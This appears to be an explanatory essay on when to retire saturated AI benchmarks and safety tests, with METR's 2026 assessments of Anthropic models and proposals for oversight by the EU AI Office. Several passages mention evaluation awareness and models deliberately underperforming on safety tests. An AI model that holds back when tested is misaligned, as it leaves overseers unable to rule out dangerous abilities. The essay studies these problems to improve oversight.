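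The procedure has three steps. First, the benchmark's makers or an outside body regularly check scores, published criticism and user complaints against the seven grounds. They then write a report that gives their reasons, a timetable, any alternatives and advice on how to read old results. Finally, they notify users, ideally through the channels where the benchmark first appeared, and mark it as retired in catalogues, much as journals mark retracted papers.

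Anyone who disagrees can appeal. The appeals process should at least have a contact person, a deadline for an answer and a way for the benchmark's makers to propose partial instead of full retirement. San Joaquin and colleagues also want a review board of independent experts. In one of their hypothetical cases, a safety institute retires a chemistry benchmark without warning because the matter is urgent. The makers appeal, fix the faults and get the new version accepted.

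Two invented reports on real benchmarks show how much the framework leaves to judgement. One partly retires the original SWE-bench because OpenAI removed about two-thirds of the tasks it checked. The other partly retires SWE-bench Lite, in which up to 19% of the tasks gave away the answer, left out vital information or suggested a wrong solution. Both benchmarks are partly retired, though the original had over three times the share of bad tasks. The framework sets no numerical thresholds, so it gives no way to tell whether either should have been fully retired.

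San Joaquin and colleagues also describe how the European Union's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, could run such a system. The office would keep a list of retired benchmarks for safety-critical abilities, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons. It would tell national authorities about each change, and companies selling models in the EU would have to update their published test results by a deadline. They also suggest that regulators could keep a model off the market if its developer had tested it on retired benchmarks.

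An official list would keep companies from waiting for one another to switch, but it would also make the office's mistakes more harmful, which is a good reason for the appeals process.

### Why safety tests are different

Developers use some tests to show that a model can't do something dangerous, such as helping someone make a weapon or carrying out AI research by itself. Automated AI research and development (R&D) counts as dangerous because models that improve other models could advance AI faster than anyone can make it safe.

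Tests that guard safety decisions are usually easier than the dangerous task itself. A model that fails the test is very unlikely to manage the real task, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. Doctors use very sensitive tests in a similar way, ruling out a disease after a negative result and ordering a better test after a positive one.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that a model with the ability would pass the test 98% of the time. How much a result should change their estimate depends on how often models without the ability pass.

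| | Harmless models that pass | Chance of the ability after a fail | Chance of the ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker generation | 30% | 0.3% | 27% |
| Stronger generation | 95% | 4% | 10% |

A fail removes almost all suspicion about a model from the weaker generation. If a model from the stronger generation passes, the suspicion stays at 10%, so the developer needs other evidence. A fail would still be somewhat reassuring, but only about one in 20 of the stronger models would fail.

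The calculation also assumes that the model performs as well as it can. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, among the problems for safety tests. If a dangerous model in the weaker generation failed the test 20% of the time because it sometimes held back, the chance that a model that failed has the dangerous ability would be 3% instead of 0.3%.

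A saturated safety test is therefore still worth running on weaker models, such as the small, cheap versions that developers release beside their best ones. It can also reveal regressions. If a new model fails a test that its predecessor passed easily, evaluators should suspect a broken set-up or a model that is deliberately underperforming, and distrust its results on harder tests too. Similarly, a safeguard test in which every model refuses every dangerous request can't rank the models, but a sudden drop in scores after an update would show that something had gone wrong.

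After a safety test is retired, the company still has to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

### The cost of retiring a test too early or too late

A developer that relies on a safety test for too long may release a dangerous model without proper safeguards. Dropping the test too soon means paying for safeguards and new tests that a harmless model doesn't need, and delaying its release.

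Let *d* be the chance that a model has the dangerous ability even though the developer would clear it on the strength of the test. Let *L* be the cost of retiring the test too late and *E* the cost of retiring it too early. The developer should stop relying on the test when *dL* is greater than (1 − *d*)*E*, which means when:

*d* > *E* / (*E* + *L*)

Suppose *d* is 0.4% for the first model and doubles with each new one, reaching 51.2% for the eighth.

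| Cost of retiring too late, compared with too early | Stop relying on the test when *d* exceeds | First model past that point |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | Eighth |
| 9 times as high | 10% | Sixth |
| 99 times as high | 1% | Third |

Retiring an ordinary benchmark too late leaves some models misranked, and retiring it too early breaks a useful record, so the two mistakes may do similar amounts of harm. But retiring a test for weapons knowledge too late could do many times more harm than retiring it too early, so the developer should stop relying on the test while its results are probably still correct.

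Nobody can estimate *L* with much accuracy, but in this example doubling a large *L* roughly halves the threshold, which moves retirement forward by only about one model.

### What developers did when their tests saturated

The obvious remedy is harder tests, which evaluators struggle to write fast enough. In June 2026, METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities without more hard tasks.

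METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions, and had also seen it choose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. Anthropic also supplied a little evidence.

By September METR was relying even more on the developer's information. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) mainly used Anthropic's scores for 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, and ran only a few tests itself. Even 212 scores can't set an upper limit if the model does nearly everything well on the tests that matter.

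Another remedy is to ask the people who use the model. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy, according to gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026). The article quotes the company as saying that the tests no longer helped rule out the next level in its safety policy. Anthropic then based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes.

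Even if all 16 people surveyed agreed, as many as 17% of their colleagues could think otherwise. In its original review of Anthropic's case, METR (2026) also criticised the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because its own tests supported the claim and nobody had reported the model automating a key field of research. The conclusion was probably right, but the survey was weak evidence for it.

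Larger surveys have a deeper problem because the answer depends on which question people are asked. When METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had changed their work, the median answer was a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of what they produced. METR expects answers about speed to overstate the gain in value, and gives reasons to doubt that even the gains in value were that large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly casts doubt on a fourfold gain that Anthropic reported in April, and suggests that a third party run the surveys and interviews.

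Developers can sometimes avoid new tests by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. In May, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not go beyond the abilities of its most capable model, which it had already assessed. This is sensible for a weaker model, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier judgement. Those judgements were also becoming less certain. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic decided the model could not yet replace its researchers, but with less confidence than for any model before it.

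A developer can also take on the requirements of a higher risk level without proof that its model belongs there. Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.6 was the first to get one. OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Longterm Wiki, the company could not rule out that the model had a "High" capability for cyberattacks. When no test can rule out a danger, treating the threshold as crossed is the cautious choice. Doing so burdens the developer each time, so a company under commercial pressure may look for reasons to avoid it.

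### What METR found at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It had lowered its confidence in that judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, according to Benzinga (2026).

The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that, under the July 2026 version of the policy, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the reason, rather than extra computing power or other inputs.

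No benchmark measures that directly, so Anthropic let METR examine its records. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

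Their main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. They compared the rate of progress since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With every developer's models included | 1.4 times |
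| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. That is reasonable, but other conclusions also fit the figures. If AI accounted for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the average rate, AI alone would have raised the rate to only about 1.7 times the average. If the fastest sustained stretch before October 2025 was 20% faster than the average, the current rate is only about 1.6 times the rate in that stretch.

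Cotra also checks whether a doubling is plausible. Better capabilities come from more computing power and better methods, so if only the methods improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to produce the doubling. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to √(labour × computing power for experiments), so doubling or tripling it with the same computing power takes four or nine times the labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out.

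Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain. It is encouraging that this matches Cotra's estimate, but she calls her estimate very uncertain, and the staff's figure has the same weaknesses as other surveys.

Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing items. The remaining public evidence is largely a benchmark index, and METR notes that the benchmarks behind it are increasingly saturated too. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) observes that METR implies it has a stronger case than it could publish.

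METR thus used broader evidence to answer a question that no single test could, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement. The evidence also has gaps. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

### Who should decide

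Developers usually know most about a test's faults. They can search their training data for leaked questions, read thousands of failed attempts and try the test on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. An outsider with only the released models would have made an estimate further from the threshold. OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks show that a company will sometimes expose faults in a test it has promoted.

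Those coding benchmarks could not delay a release, though. When a test can, the developer has reasons to misuse the decision to retire it in two ways. It may keep relying on an old test that its models still fail, even after better evidence suggests the models are dangerous. Or it may wait until a model passes and then declare the test too easy to be informative. That claim may well be true, as the earlier example showed, but acting on it removes the test just when it could delay a release.

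The developer also bears only part of the harm from a mistake. In the example where retiring a benchmark too late is 99 times as bad as retiring it too early, the right time to retire it was at the third model. A company that expected to bear an eleventh of the harm from retiring too late would treat that mistake as only 9 times as bad, and would wait until the sixth model.

Anthropic's August report shows how this can work without any false statement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public wording, "less than two", with the private version that METR read. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, which supports the public claim. But the private version added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly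 two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Outside evaluators reduce the conflict of interest without removing it. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work. METR could disclose that Anthropic had cut material and whether its findings depended on that material. But Anthropic alone decided what to cut, and halfway through the work Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR admits that it could lose future access if it criticises such decisions. It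 also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic.

Even the short summaries that METR writes before a release involve some negotiation. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) drafted the text, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final version.

A public body with legal powers would not depend on the company's goodwill. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic's evidence. The AI Office could play a similar role in Europe under the plan San Joaquin and colleagues describe. It would need staff who can judge tests that even the developers find hard to interpret.

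Authority should be divided according to how much harm each kind of mistake could do. A developer should be free to stop treating a test as proof of safety at any time, since doing so only makes it more careful. If it wants to ignore a result that would trigger safeguards, it should have to convince an outside reviewer who has seen the evidence, and keep the safeguards in place until then. The developer would still tell the reviewer what it knows about the test's faults, but it could not use them to exempt itself from the safeguards.

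Safety tests also need a shorter notice period before retirement. The invented report on SWE-bench allowed six months, which is reasonable for a widely used coding benchmark. But safety tests may have to assess several new models in that time, as METR published evaluations of three successive Mythos models in the five months from June to November 2026. A safety test that can no longer rule out danger should stop being used for that purpose immediately, and any appeal can follow.
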